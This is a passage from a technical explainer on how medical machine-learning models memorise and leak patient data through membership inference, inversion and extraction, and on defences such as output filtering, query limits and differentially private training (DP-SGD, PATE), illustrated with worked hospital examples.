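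For each of six diagnoses, the researchers chose 200 training patients and 200 held-out patients and matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes. About half of the patients had the diagnosis. The researchers prompted the model to write a note about each patient, and another language model judged whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. The AUC here compares patients who have the diagnosis with those who don't, and 0.5 is again chance.

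| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, training patients | Advantage over held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The last row contains no medical information. A relative, a billing clerk or anyone who sees an appointment reminder might know all of it. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The gap between training and held-out patients was about 0.3 for both, so most of the success above chance came from the patients' own records.

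With the same appointment details, 96% of the generated notes contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. Each of these drew on 2.8 different notes on average, so details of one visit can lead the model to repeat text from others.

Much of the copied text was harmless. Standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient doesn't have, made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied stretches also appeared in other patients' notes. Counting only matching words would therefore exaggerate the breach.

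When the model attributed HIV to a patient based on the appointment details, it was right every time in this test. That result may not hold more widely, because nearly half of the tested patients had HIV, compared with 1% of all the patients in the training data. The test included only about 110 patients without HIV, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, in a group where 1% have HIV, about half or more of the attributions would be wrong.

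The results also may not carry over to a finished product. Ronaghi and colleagues didn't remove names before training, and they tested the model before the additional training that turns it into a chatbot. That training might suppress copied notes, or it might make the model more likely to answer questions about a named patient.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker leak in Llemr, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records. They ran a membership test based on the model's loss on the answer, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 held-out pairs. The AUC was 0.54, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the test identified 1.46% of the training pairs. It did about as well (1.59%) when another language model had reworded the pairs,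 so the attacker doesn't need the exact text.

Part of the difference may be that Llemr's training data contained no real names or birth dates that an attacker could use to prompt for a particular patient's details. The tests also measured different things. A loss averaged over a whole answer might not reveal a single memorised detail, and Nemecek and colleagues didn't try to extract records.

### Coded health records

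In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used both held-out patients and canaries. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and ran three tests.

In the first test, the model had to predict 100 consecutive tokens of a patient's history from the tokens before them. Longer prompts improved predictions for both training patients and held-out ones. With prompts of 320 to 400 tokens, the fully trained model was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for the training patients.

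The researchers next tried to reveal a diagnosis of depression. They prompted the model with the shortest opening that distinguished a patient's history from all others in the training data, and generated 20 continuations.

| Patients | Continuations with depression, training patients | Continuations with depression, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
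| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model's output mentioned depression somewhat more often for patients who had it, but no more often when their records were in the training data. The model was making a weak medical inference from the prompt. The test could still have missed some memorized diagnoses, because the prompts were very short and the generated text may have ended long before the point in a patient's history where the diagnosis appears.

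For the canary test, the researchers trained a second model on the same histories after adding a randomly chosen A or B to the end of each. They then measured how well the model predicted each patient's letter.

| Model | AUC, training patients | AUC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 228,508 patients, early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| All 228,508 patients, best version | 0.549 | 0.500 |
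| 1,000 patients, deliberately overfitted | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The overfitted model shows that the test can detect strong memorisation. The full model's 0.549 is small but well outside the margin of error, so the model retained something about individual patients that medical knowledge can't explain. The audit recovered few of the planted letters with high confidence, and recovering one is not the same as recovering a diagnosis. It found no reliable way to reconstruct a real patient's history, though a stronger attack might succeed.

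### Medical scans

Scans present the same measurement problem because healthy brains look alike. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) addressed this by measuring how closely real test images resemble the training images. The researchers generated 1,000 brain scans or chest X-rays with a diffusion model and another 1,000 with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, then matched each generated image to the training image it correlated with most strongly. The diffusion model copied its training images much more than StyleGAN did, and copied more when the training set was smaller.

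Correlation detects copies best when they are almost exact. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (2023) instead trained a network to recognise altered versions of the same scan, then used it to search for copies in the output of models trained on CT scans of the heart's arteries and MRI scans of the knee. Both kinds of model had memorised training scans.

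A copied scan may expose the patient even if it has no name on it. *MemControl* (2024) points out that some networks can tell whether two images belong to the same person. An attacker who has one of a patient's scans could use such a network to find a copy of another of that patient's scans among the generated images. This matters because hospitals generate artificial scans largely to share them in place of real ones.

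### Genomic sequences

A person can't replace a leaked genome, and a few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify most people. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 short DNA sequences each, to imitate a small research cohort. The sequences came from bacteria, yeast, a standard multi-species collection or a random generator, and none came from patients. The researchers added 100 canaries (random 64-letter sequences) to the training data, a quarter of them once and the rest 5, 10 or 20 times. They then gave each model the start of a canary, generated up to 1,000 continuations, and compared the probability the model assigned to the true continuation with the probabilities of the generated ones.

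| Model | Parameters | Success, planted once | Success, planted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 8–12% | 88–100% |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | Lower than with 20 copies | 18–40% |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 12–15% | 12–15% |
| Evo, real DNA | 7 billion | 100% | 100% |

These percentages probably reflect how often a model ranked a canary high among the candidates. They don't show that it could write the canary out unaided. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each letter. A perfect prediction scores 1, guessing evenly among the four DNA letters scores 4, and a confidently wrong model can score much higher. SimpleDNALM's average perplexity on the canaries was between 3.8 and 3.9, so it couldn't have written out many of them. DNABERT-2's rate hardly changed with repetition, so some of its successes may be chance. Testing it on canaries that the researchers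 had never planted would help to settle this.

The set-up also made memorisation unusually easy, because the repeated canaries added 900 sequences to the 1,000 real ones. Membership tests, which used the ordinary training sequences, gave AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 in all 16 combinations of model and data. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on a small cohort should therefore expect some leakage, even if nobody can extract whole sequences.

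### Repetition, small datasets and larger models

Nasr and colleagues targeted duplicated images because a model is orders of magnitude more likely to memorise them. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, instead write that models memorise rare and unique text at much higher rates than common text, and cite the GPT-2 attack. That attack showed that a model can memorise text from a single document, but not that it memorises such text more often than common text.

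Doctors often copy a passage from one visit's note into the next, so text in medical notes can be unique to one patient yet frequently repeated. Ronaghi and colleagues classed some copied stretches of text as medically revealing and specific to one patient, and 37.5% of these appeared in several of that patient's notes.

Removing exact duplicates only partly solves the problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that standard deduplication methods leave such copies in place. A doctor who updates one line of an old note before reusing it creates this kind of copy.

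Small datasets also increase the risk, as the overfitted health-record model and the brain scans showed. Aroua and colleagues note that one membership test reached an AUC of about 0.9 on small fine-tuned language models, while others stayed near 0.5 on large models trained on huge, varied collections. Hospitals usually fine-tune existing models because few have enough data to train one from scratch.

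Stopping training early only partly prevents copying. In the Yale study, a medical version of Llama 3 was repeating much more of its training data after three or four passes over the records, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. After seven passes, 7.5% of its outputs contained a stretch of copied text, and after ten passes 11.6% did.

Larger models generally repeat more of their training data. Li and colleagues found text copied from clinical guidelines in 10.5% of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meditron, a medical language model, and in 21.8% of outputs from the 70-billion-parameter version. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that repetition correlated strongly with size across several families of public models, and that over 30 million different 50-token sequences were extracted from one model with 6 billion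 parameters. Among the genomic models, Evo was the largest and leaked most, but DNABERT-2 resisted extraction better than the much smaller SimpleDNALM. Size may not be the only reason for Evo's result, because it also had a different design and the researchers fine-tuned it by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

Further training on other data doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on medical exam questions, it still repeated most of the guideline passages it had repeated before. With the longest prompts, the original and fine-tuned versions shared 87% of their copied passages. A hospital that fine-tunes another institution's model may therefore expose that institution's training data.

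## Limiting what the service returns

A provider can change what customers see without retraining the model. If the hospital offers its readmission predictor online, it can filter the output by rounding the scores, dropping some of them or adding noise. It can also restrict who sends queries and how many they send. The model still contains whatever it has memorised, so the protection depends on how much of that gets through the filter.

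### Rounding and shortening the answer

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding scores as a defence against their own black-box face reconstruction attack. The attack relies on tiny changes in the score, which rounding usually hides. They rounded the scores of their simplest network to multiples of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. However, they did not adapt the attack to the rounding, for example by making larger changes to the image. Later label-only inversion attacks don't need scores.

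Rounding protects much less against membership tests. The table shows how often a shadow-model attack was right about two networks, one trained on the Texas hospital records and one on shoppers' purchases. Each network sorted records into 100 classes, and half of the records used to test the attack came from the network's training data.

| What the network returns | Hospital records | Purchases |
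|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 83% | 92% |
| The three highest scores | 83% | 92% |
| All scores, rounded to one decimal place | 81% | 89% |
| The label and its score | 82% | 89% |
| The label only | 73% | 66% |

Leaving out the lower scores barely affects the attack, because the top score contains most of the useful information. If the service returns no scores, the attacker can still use the network's mistakes, which are more common on records it wasn't trained on.

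A membership test can still use a rounded score. Suppose the predictor gives the 34-year-old with the rare metabolic disorder a score of 0.7491 for readmission and 0.2509 for no readmission. His average readmission score is 0.70 in models trained with his record and 0.10 in models trained without it. With the exact score, the likelihood-ratio attack compares the heights of the two bell curves at 0.7491. With a rounded score of 0.7, the attacker knows only that the true score is between 0.65 and 0.75. About 19% of models trained with his record would give a score in that range, compared with 0.19% of models trained without it. If the service returns only "high risk", meaning a score above 0.5, 80% of models trained with his record would give that answer, compared with 1.4% of the others.

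| What the attacker sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7491, 0.2509) | 218 | 69% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 98 | 50% |
| "High risk" | 57 | 37% |

The last column assumes that one candidate in a hundred was in the training data. Rounding makes the attacker less certain, but even the label alone raises the probability that a candidate was in the data from 1% to 37%. Label-only attacks can recover more of the signal by sending altered versions of the record.

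### Adding noise to the scores

Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, add noise designed to mislead the attacker:

1. The provider trains its own membership classifier, which reads a list of scores and estimates whether the record was in the training data.
2. For each query, the provider looks for a small change to the scores that brings this estimate close to 50%. The new scores must still add up to one, and the top label must stay the same.
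3. The provider applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.

For example, changing (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3) moves the scores by 0.4 in total. If the scores may move by no more than 0.1 on average, the provider could make this change at most a quarter of the time. The provider doesn't know which classifier the attacker will use, but noise that misleads one classifier often misleads another.

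Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard to leave the predicted label unchanged because even a 1% loss of accuracy might be intolerable in healthcare. This also leaves the model open to attacks that use only the label. On the Texas hospital data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that MemGuard reduced a score-based attack's accuracy from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is chance. Their label-only attack was 80.3% accurate with or without MemGuard.

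The score attack's 50.0% accuracy should have been a warning sign, because anyone who sees the scores also sees the label, and guessing that every correctly predicted record is a member was right 73.9% of the time. The score attack did worse because its designers had tuned it on models without MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend this guess as a routine check. If an attack that uses scores does much worse than the guess, the defence has probably only hidden the signal from that attack.

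*Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (2020) introduced prediction purification, which rewrites the scores to remove detail that the customer doesn't need. It preserves the label, so label-only attacks should still work. A later version, *Purifier* (2022), is meant to make members and non-members look alike in their labels as well as their scores, and reports negligible loss of utility. But if a predictor is right for 99% of its training patients and 80% of others, a filter can hide that gap only by giving some training patients wrong answers or by improving the answers for everyone else. The wrong answers would matter if those patients returned to the hospital for care.

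A simpler method adds random noise to the model's raw scores before the software converts them to probabilities. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that this reduced membership leakage, but that the amount of noise needed varied by model. If the service draws new noise for every query, a customer could send the same record 100 times and average the raw scores, reducing the noise by a factor of ten.

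### Why average results were misleading

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how a defence that doesn't protect everyone can pass the usual tests. Suppose a defence reveals whether one particular patient was in the training data but reveals nothing about 9,999 others. On average, an attacker does hardly better than chance, and adding more well-protected patients brings the average even closer to chance, yet that one patient has no privacy. Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate doesn't fix this, because that rate is also an average over all members.

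With real data, too, an attack's average success can hide how exposed some records are. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to run the likelihood-ratio attack on each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. Few developers could train 20,000 models, so they propose planting about 500 canaries that behave like the most exposed records, such as mislabelled images, and measuring the attack on those alone, which takes only 64 models.

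They used this method on five defences. One of them, HAMP, changes the training slightly and then replaces the model's scores with random ones in the same order. The standard attack on HAMP found 2.1% of ordinary training members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A label-only attack, which sent 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions of each image, found almost three times as many. Attacks on HAMP and two other defences found roughly 30% to 70% of mislabelled canaries. One of those two, which trains the final model on synthetic images, ranked among the most private by the usual measure but second worst on canaries.

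None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. HAMP leaked ten times as much as a slightly more accurate version of DP-SGD, even though that version used so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was almost meaningless. All these tests used CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs. A mislabelled photograph is an extreme case, but hospital files also contain errors, such as miscoded diagnoses.

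### Limiting queries and users

Hiding the scores forces many attackers to send more queries, so a provider can also limit the number of queries. The table shows how many records a customer could test in 30 days with a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Label-only attack | Initial queries | Queries per record | Records tested in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to a patient record | 0 | 10,000 | 3 |
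| Boundary search around a photograph | 0 | 2,500 | 12 |
| DHAttack | 20,000 | 30 | 333 |
| OSLO | 0 | 1 | 30,000 |

*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DHAttack. The attacker has the service label 20,000 of their own images, then trains shadow models on them. To test a photograph, the attacker blends it step by step into a plain white image and counts the steps until the label changes. If the change takes more steps on the target model than on shadow models trained without the photograph, the photograph was probably in the target model's training data.

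In *OSLO*, the attacker works almost entirely offline, altering the photograph just enough that models not trained on it mislabel it. The attacker then sends the altered photograph to the service once, and a correct label suggests that the original was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, up to 96.2% of the photographs the attack identified as training data were identified correctly, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier label-only attack. These are the best results at settings that find more than 1% of the training photographs, so the attack may miss most of them. Both methods need data similar to the training data, and a hospital's patient records may be harder to imitate than small photographs.

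An attacker can also get around a limit by copying the model. In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) train a copy on the service's labels and run all their membership tests on the copy. They report that this takes about as many queries as earlier attacks need to test 1% of the training records, and that accuracy stays within a percentage point of an attack on the original model. However, their published rule treats records close to the decision boundary as members, whereas other label-only attacks treat records far from it as members, so the result needs checking.

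Monitoring can detect the older attacks, which send thousands of near-identical records. It is less likely to detect a single altered photograph or DHAttack's initial queries, which can look like ordinary use. Attackers can also open several accounts, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out, so a query limit works only if the provider checks who is behind each one. The hospital could restrict its predictor to named clinicians. That would exclude anonymous attackers and give investigators a named account to start from, but it would not stop a dishonest clinician or someone with a stolen password.

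Query limits are more useful against face reconstruction. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the label-only attack BREP-MI would need 10 to 16 days for each person.

### Hiding small changes in the input

Label-only attacks work by finding where a small change to the input changes the answer. In January 2026 researchers proposed a way to hide these changes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, have the service make many copies of each query, add random noise to each copy, run the model on all of them and return the most common label. The answer then stays the same for every input within a distance R of the query:

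R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is an upper limit for any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, R is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. The limits are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the provider accepts a small probability α that they are wrong. Someone who sees the label and must guess which of two inputs within this distance produced it is right at most 50% + α/2 of the time, or 50.5% if α is 1%.

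This guarantee covers the record in the query, such as a current patient's, but not the training data. The evidence for training faces is an experiment with BREP-MI on a network that recognises 1,000 celebrities. The service ran the network 100 times per query.

| Noise (σ) | Accuracy of the service | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
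| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.1, attack success fell to 4%. DP-SGD was less effective, with attack success at 44% and accuracy at 97.3%. But Jin and colleagues ran BREP-MI with its recommended settings. An attacker who adapted to the noise, perhaps by probing further from each face, might do better.

The method reduced accuracy more and gave less protection on patient data. Jin and colleagues tested it on insurance records, assuming an attacker who sees that someone is "high risk" and knows everything in the record except age. Without protection, the attacker could typically narrow the age to a range of 23.5 years. With 5,000 model runs per query, the range grew to 27.7 years, but the service's accuracy fell from 100% to 92.9%. More noise widened the range to 30 years and reduced accuracy to 84.2%. The method also doesn't prevent a customer from copying the model, and the researchers did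 not test it against membership inference.

### Current services and downloadable models

In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues found that face recognition services commonly returned a precise confidence score along with the name. Amazon's Rekognition still returns percentages with its matches. The website for the cancer predictor LORIS rounds its probabilities, but researchers still estimated the model's parameters.

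None of these protections works against someone who can download the model, because that person can run it without the filter. Fredrikson and colleagues saw no obvious way to make the gradients less precise for such an attacker while keeping the model useful. Jia and colleagues also intended MemGuard for apps on customers' phones, but anyone who extracts the model from the app can skip the noise. When Aerni and colleagues removed HAMP's random scores, the standard attack became significantly stronger. A provider that plans to publish a model, or thinks the file might leak, therefore has to limit what the parameters contain.

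## Training with differential privacy

Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model's final parameters. This limit holds no matter what else an attacker knows or what they do with the model.

### The definition

Training involves random choices, so the same records can produce many different models. Let M be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

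Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller privacy budget ε gives stronger protection. The factor e^ε is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and about 2,981 when ε is 8.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) recommends a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition of differential privacy, so with a δ of 1/10,000, a hospital with 10,000 patients could publish one patient's file on average.

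The same limit applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1:

average score with the record ≤ e^ε × (average score without it) + δ

In the hospital example, the 34-year-old with the rare metabolic disorder had an average readmission score of 0.70 with his record in the training data and 0.10 without it. If the hospital trained with ε = 1 and his score without the record stayed at 0.10, his score with it could be at most 0.27. Memorisation of his record would fall from 0.60 to 0.17 or less. The 78-year-old's scores of 0.82 and 0.81 are already within the limit for ε = 1.

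### DP-SGD

The usual way to meet the definition with a neural network is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Abadi and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. The computer draws a random batch, giving each record the same small probability q of being in it.
2. For each record in the batch, it calculates a separate gradient g, which shows how the loss on that record would change with each parameter.
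3. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit C down to length C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to the total for each parameter, and divides by the expected batch size.
5. It moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the result.
6. An accounting program adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

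Suppose C is 1, σ is 4 and the model has two parameters. The 34-year-old's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the computer clips it to (0.6, 0.8). The 78-year-old's is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The noise has a standard deviation of 4, so it hides either patient's contribution. But if 100 patients in the batch have gradients like the 78-year-old's, their total is (30, 40), which stands out from the noise. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common while learning very little about any one of them.

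Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of adding noise only to the finished parameters because nobody has a tight estimate of how much one record can change them, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

The total privacy cost is roughly:

ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ

Doubling the noise halves ε, and quadrupling the number of training steps, T, doubles ε. A small dataset is harder to protect because a batch of a given size is a larger share of it.

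The accounting method also affects the reported ε. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier method gave an ε of 9.34. The "moments accountant" that Abadi and colleagues introduced gave 1.26 for the same training because its proof was tighter. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) lists several later papers that tightened the proof further. A reported ε is therefore an upper limit on the leak rather than a measurement of it.

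DP-SGD also makes training harder. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), calculating a separate gradient for every record takes much more computation and memory, and the results depend heavily on settings such as C, σ and the batch size.

### PATE

*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) describes PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which adds noise to votes instead of gradients. The developer splits the private records into separate groups and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label of each record in a public, unlabelled collection, and the software adds random noise to the vote counts before it picks the label with the highest count. A "student" model learns from the public records and these noisy labels.

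For example, the hospital could train 100 teachers on 100 patients each. If 85 teachers vote "high risk" and 15 vote "low risk", removing one patient can change only one teacher's vote, so the result is at worst 84 to 16. Moderate noise will rarely change the winner, and the label reveals almost nothing about that patient. But every label uses some of the privacy budget. The hospital also needs suitable public records, and enough private ones to train many useful teachers.

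### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Take one record, and let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would call that record a member. If the record was in the training data, the probability that the model falls in S is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

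By the same reasoning, differential privacy limits how much an attacker can raise their estimate of the probability that a given person was in the training data. The values in the table are for δ = 0.

| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 15% | 60% |
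| 8 | No useful limit | 97% |

The likelihood-ratio attack raised the probability that the 34-year-old's record was in the training data from 1% to 69%. Training with ε = 1 would prevent any attack from raising it above 2.7%. With ε = 8, the formula allows a true-positive rate of up to 298%, which sets no limit because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

A model trained with a large ε may leak little, even though its privacy guarantee is nearly meaningless. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's parameters and may control all the other training records, and the proof also covers someone who sees the noisy gradient from every step. A customer who sees only the finished model's answers has far less information. In the tests on small photographs, models trained with DP-SGD leaked less than models protected by any of five other defences, even with a large ε. But those tests measured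 particular attacks, and only a small ε rules out more successful ones.

### Several scans from one patient

The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If a patient supplied k records, the limit for all of them together is k times as large:

ε for the patient = k × (ε for one record)

If training protects each scan at ε = 1, a patient with five scans in the training data is protected only at ε = 5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raises the limit on an attack's true-positive rate from 0.27% to about 15%. The allowance δ also grows by a factor of about 86, but if it starts at one in a million, it stays below 0.01%.

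Medical datasets often contain several scans per patient. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues trained models with DP-SGD on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections, counting each X-ray as one record. One collection, mostly from intensive care, has 193,361 X-rays of 54,176 patients, an average of 3.6 each, so an ε of 1 per X-ray is about 3.6 for the average patient there. The sickest patients probably have the most X-rays and therefore get the weakest protection.

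A buyer who sees only "ε = 1" can't tell whether the guarantee covers single scans or whole patients. A guarantee for whole patients requires sampling patients instead of scans, combining the gradients of all of a patient's scans, and clipping the combined gradient to length C. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues left this to future work. Their software handles single training examples, and one of their collections doesn't record which X-rays belong to the same patient. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, had the same problem with a collection of 1.3 million scans.

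### Reconstruction and very large budgets

A membership test has to recover only a yes or a no, while reconstructing a scan means recovering a great deal of information. The same amount of noise therefore protects better against reconstruction. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, quantify this. When every step uses all the training records:

chance of reconstruction ≤ exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √(T / 2σ²))²)

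Here κ is the chance that the attacker could have produced a good enough copy without the model. The limit applies as long as the first square root is larger than the second. Suppose T / 2σ² is 1. A standard conversion then gives an ε of about 7.8 when δ is 0.00001. This ε is too large to protect against membership tests.

| Chance of success without the model | Highest chance with it |
|---|---|
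| One in a million | 0.06% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 10% | 77% |

An attacker with no idea what a scan looks like still has almost no chance of recovering it, but one who has narrowed it down to ten candidates may well identify it. Hayes and colleagues also found that DP-SGD settings with the same ε can give significantly different reconstruction rates.

Actual attacks fail at even larger values of ε. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) tested an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to recover that one from the finished model. The attack worked on handwritten digits when the model was trained without differential privacy, but differential privacy stopped it even with a large ε and almost no loss of accuracy. The attack also failed if the attacker didn't know the model's random initial parameters. Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker every noisy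 gradient as well. Their attack began to work well on digits when ε was between 100 and 1,000, and on small colour photographs when it was between 1,000 and 10,000.

Ziller and colleagues studied the question with medical images. The table shows their results for 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted by whether the patient needed immediate treatment. The second column measures how well the model predicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next two columns give theoretical limits on reconstruction, first for an attacker who can check guesses against the original photograph and then for one who can't. The last column shows how well an actual attack succeeded.

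| ε | Prediction quality | Limit, attacker has the original | Limit, attacker lacks it | Actual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.37 | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this attack, a dishonest operator runs the server that coordinates training across several hospitals. The operator designs the network so that the gradients a hospital sends back contain a copy of a training image. Someone who has only the finished model gets much less information.

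A rough calculation shows why an ε of one billion stops this attack, even though it sounds like no protection. If the clipped gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over 50,000 pixel values, each value is about 0.0045. The noise in the experiment had a standard deviation of 0.02 at this ε, more than four times as large, so the copied image is mostly noise. A membership test on the same gradient would still succeed easily, because someone who already has the photograph can check all 50,000 values against it at once. The combined signal has a strength of 1 against the same noise of 0.02.

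Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy. They also warn against treating the result as permission to use any ε, because future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits. With an ε of 10¹⁵, their attack recovered 39% of a set of liver scans almost perfectly.

Their argument depends on membership tests being of "very low practical relevance". Two of them, Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rückert, were later senior authors of the 2026 audit that linked some patients to medical models with nearly 100% certainty. An ε of one billion does not guarantee those patients any privacy.

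### Why a face can still leak

In a face classifier, a whole class may consist of one person's photographs. If an employee has twenty photographs in the training data and ε is 1 for each photograph, ε is 20 for all of them together. Removing them all could then change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee hides whether any one photograph was in the data, but it places no useful limit on what the model reveals about her face.

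Zhang and colleagues tested differential privacy against their inversion attack, GMI. They couldn't train a useful face recogniser with differential privacy, so they used handwritten digits. Even at ε = 0.1, the attack recovered more than a control that relied only on public images, and in some cases it worked better than at the weaker privacy setting of ε = 1. They suggest that a model that can't learn the details of single images may learn the general features of a class better, which are what the attacker wants. The training data had more than 6,000 images of each digit, so an ε of 0.1 per image gave a combined ε of over 600 for each digit.

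The developer could count all of a person's photographs as one record, using the procedure described for patients. However, this conflicts with the purpose of a face classifier, which has to depend on a person's photographs to recognise that person. Suppose the classifier lists 500 employees, and a version trained without one woman's photographs would give her name to a new picture of her 0.2% of the time, the rate expected by chance. With an ε of 1 for the whole person, a version trained on her photographs could recognise her at most 0.54% of the time. Recognising her 90% of the time would require an ε of at least 6.1, which offers her little protection.

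A matching service avoids this conflict because the enrolled employees needn't be in the training data. Its developer could protect all of a person's training photos together, and the service could still recognise the employees.

### The simulated warfarin trial

In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether differential privacy could stop their attack on the warfarin model without harming patients. DP-SGD didn't yet exist in its current form. They used one method that adds noise to the function a linear regression minimises, and another that fits the regression to artificial patient records drawn from a noisy histogram of the real ones.

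After measuring the model's accuracy, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial. Each simulated patient went through it three times, starting once on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, once on a dose based on the ordinary model, and once on a dose based on a differentially private one. After the first two days, the simulation included clinic visits at which the patient's clotting speed was measured and the dose was adjusted by established rules. The researchers then used published statistics to convert the clotting measurements into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

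With ε at 5 or below, the private models generally made all three outcomes more likely than the fixed dose did, and the risk of death was up to 1.26 times as high. The histogram method was a partial exception, since it didn't significantly increase bleeding when ε was above 1. The private models showed some benefit over the fixed dose only when ε was 20 or more, but the private regression stopped the attack on patients' genes only when ε was 1 or less, so no setting both protected the genes and improved treatment.

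A clinic that saw these results would keep the fixed dose, which uses nobody's data. The trial shows that an error in the first few doses can matter even when doctors correct it later. But the trial is old and tested two early methods on only 2,644 training patients, so it doesn't show that private medical models are generally dangerous.

### Accuracy in recent medical models

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical deep learning, published up to March 2025. The table gives some of the results they collected, with each study's ε in brackets. AUC here measures how well a model distinguishes patients with the condition from those without it.

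| Data | Measure | No differential privacy | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
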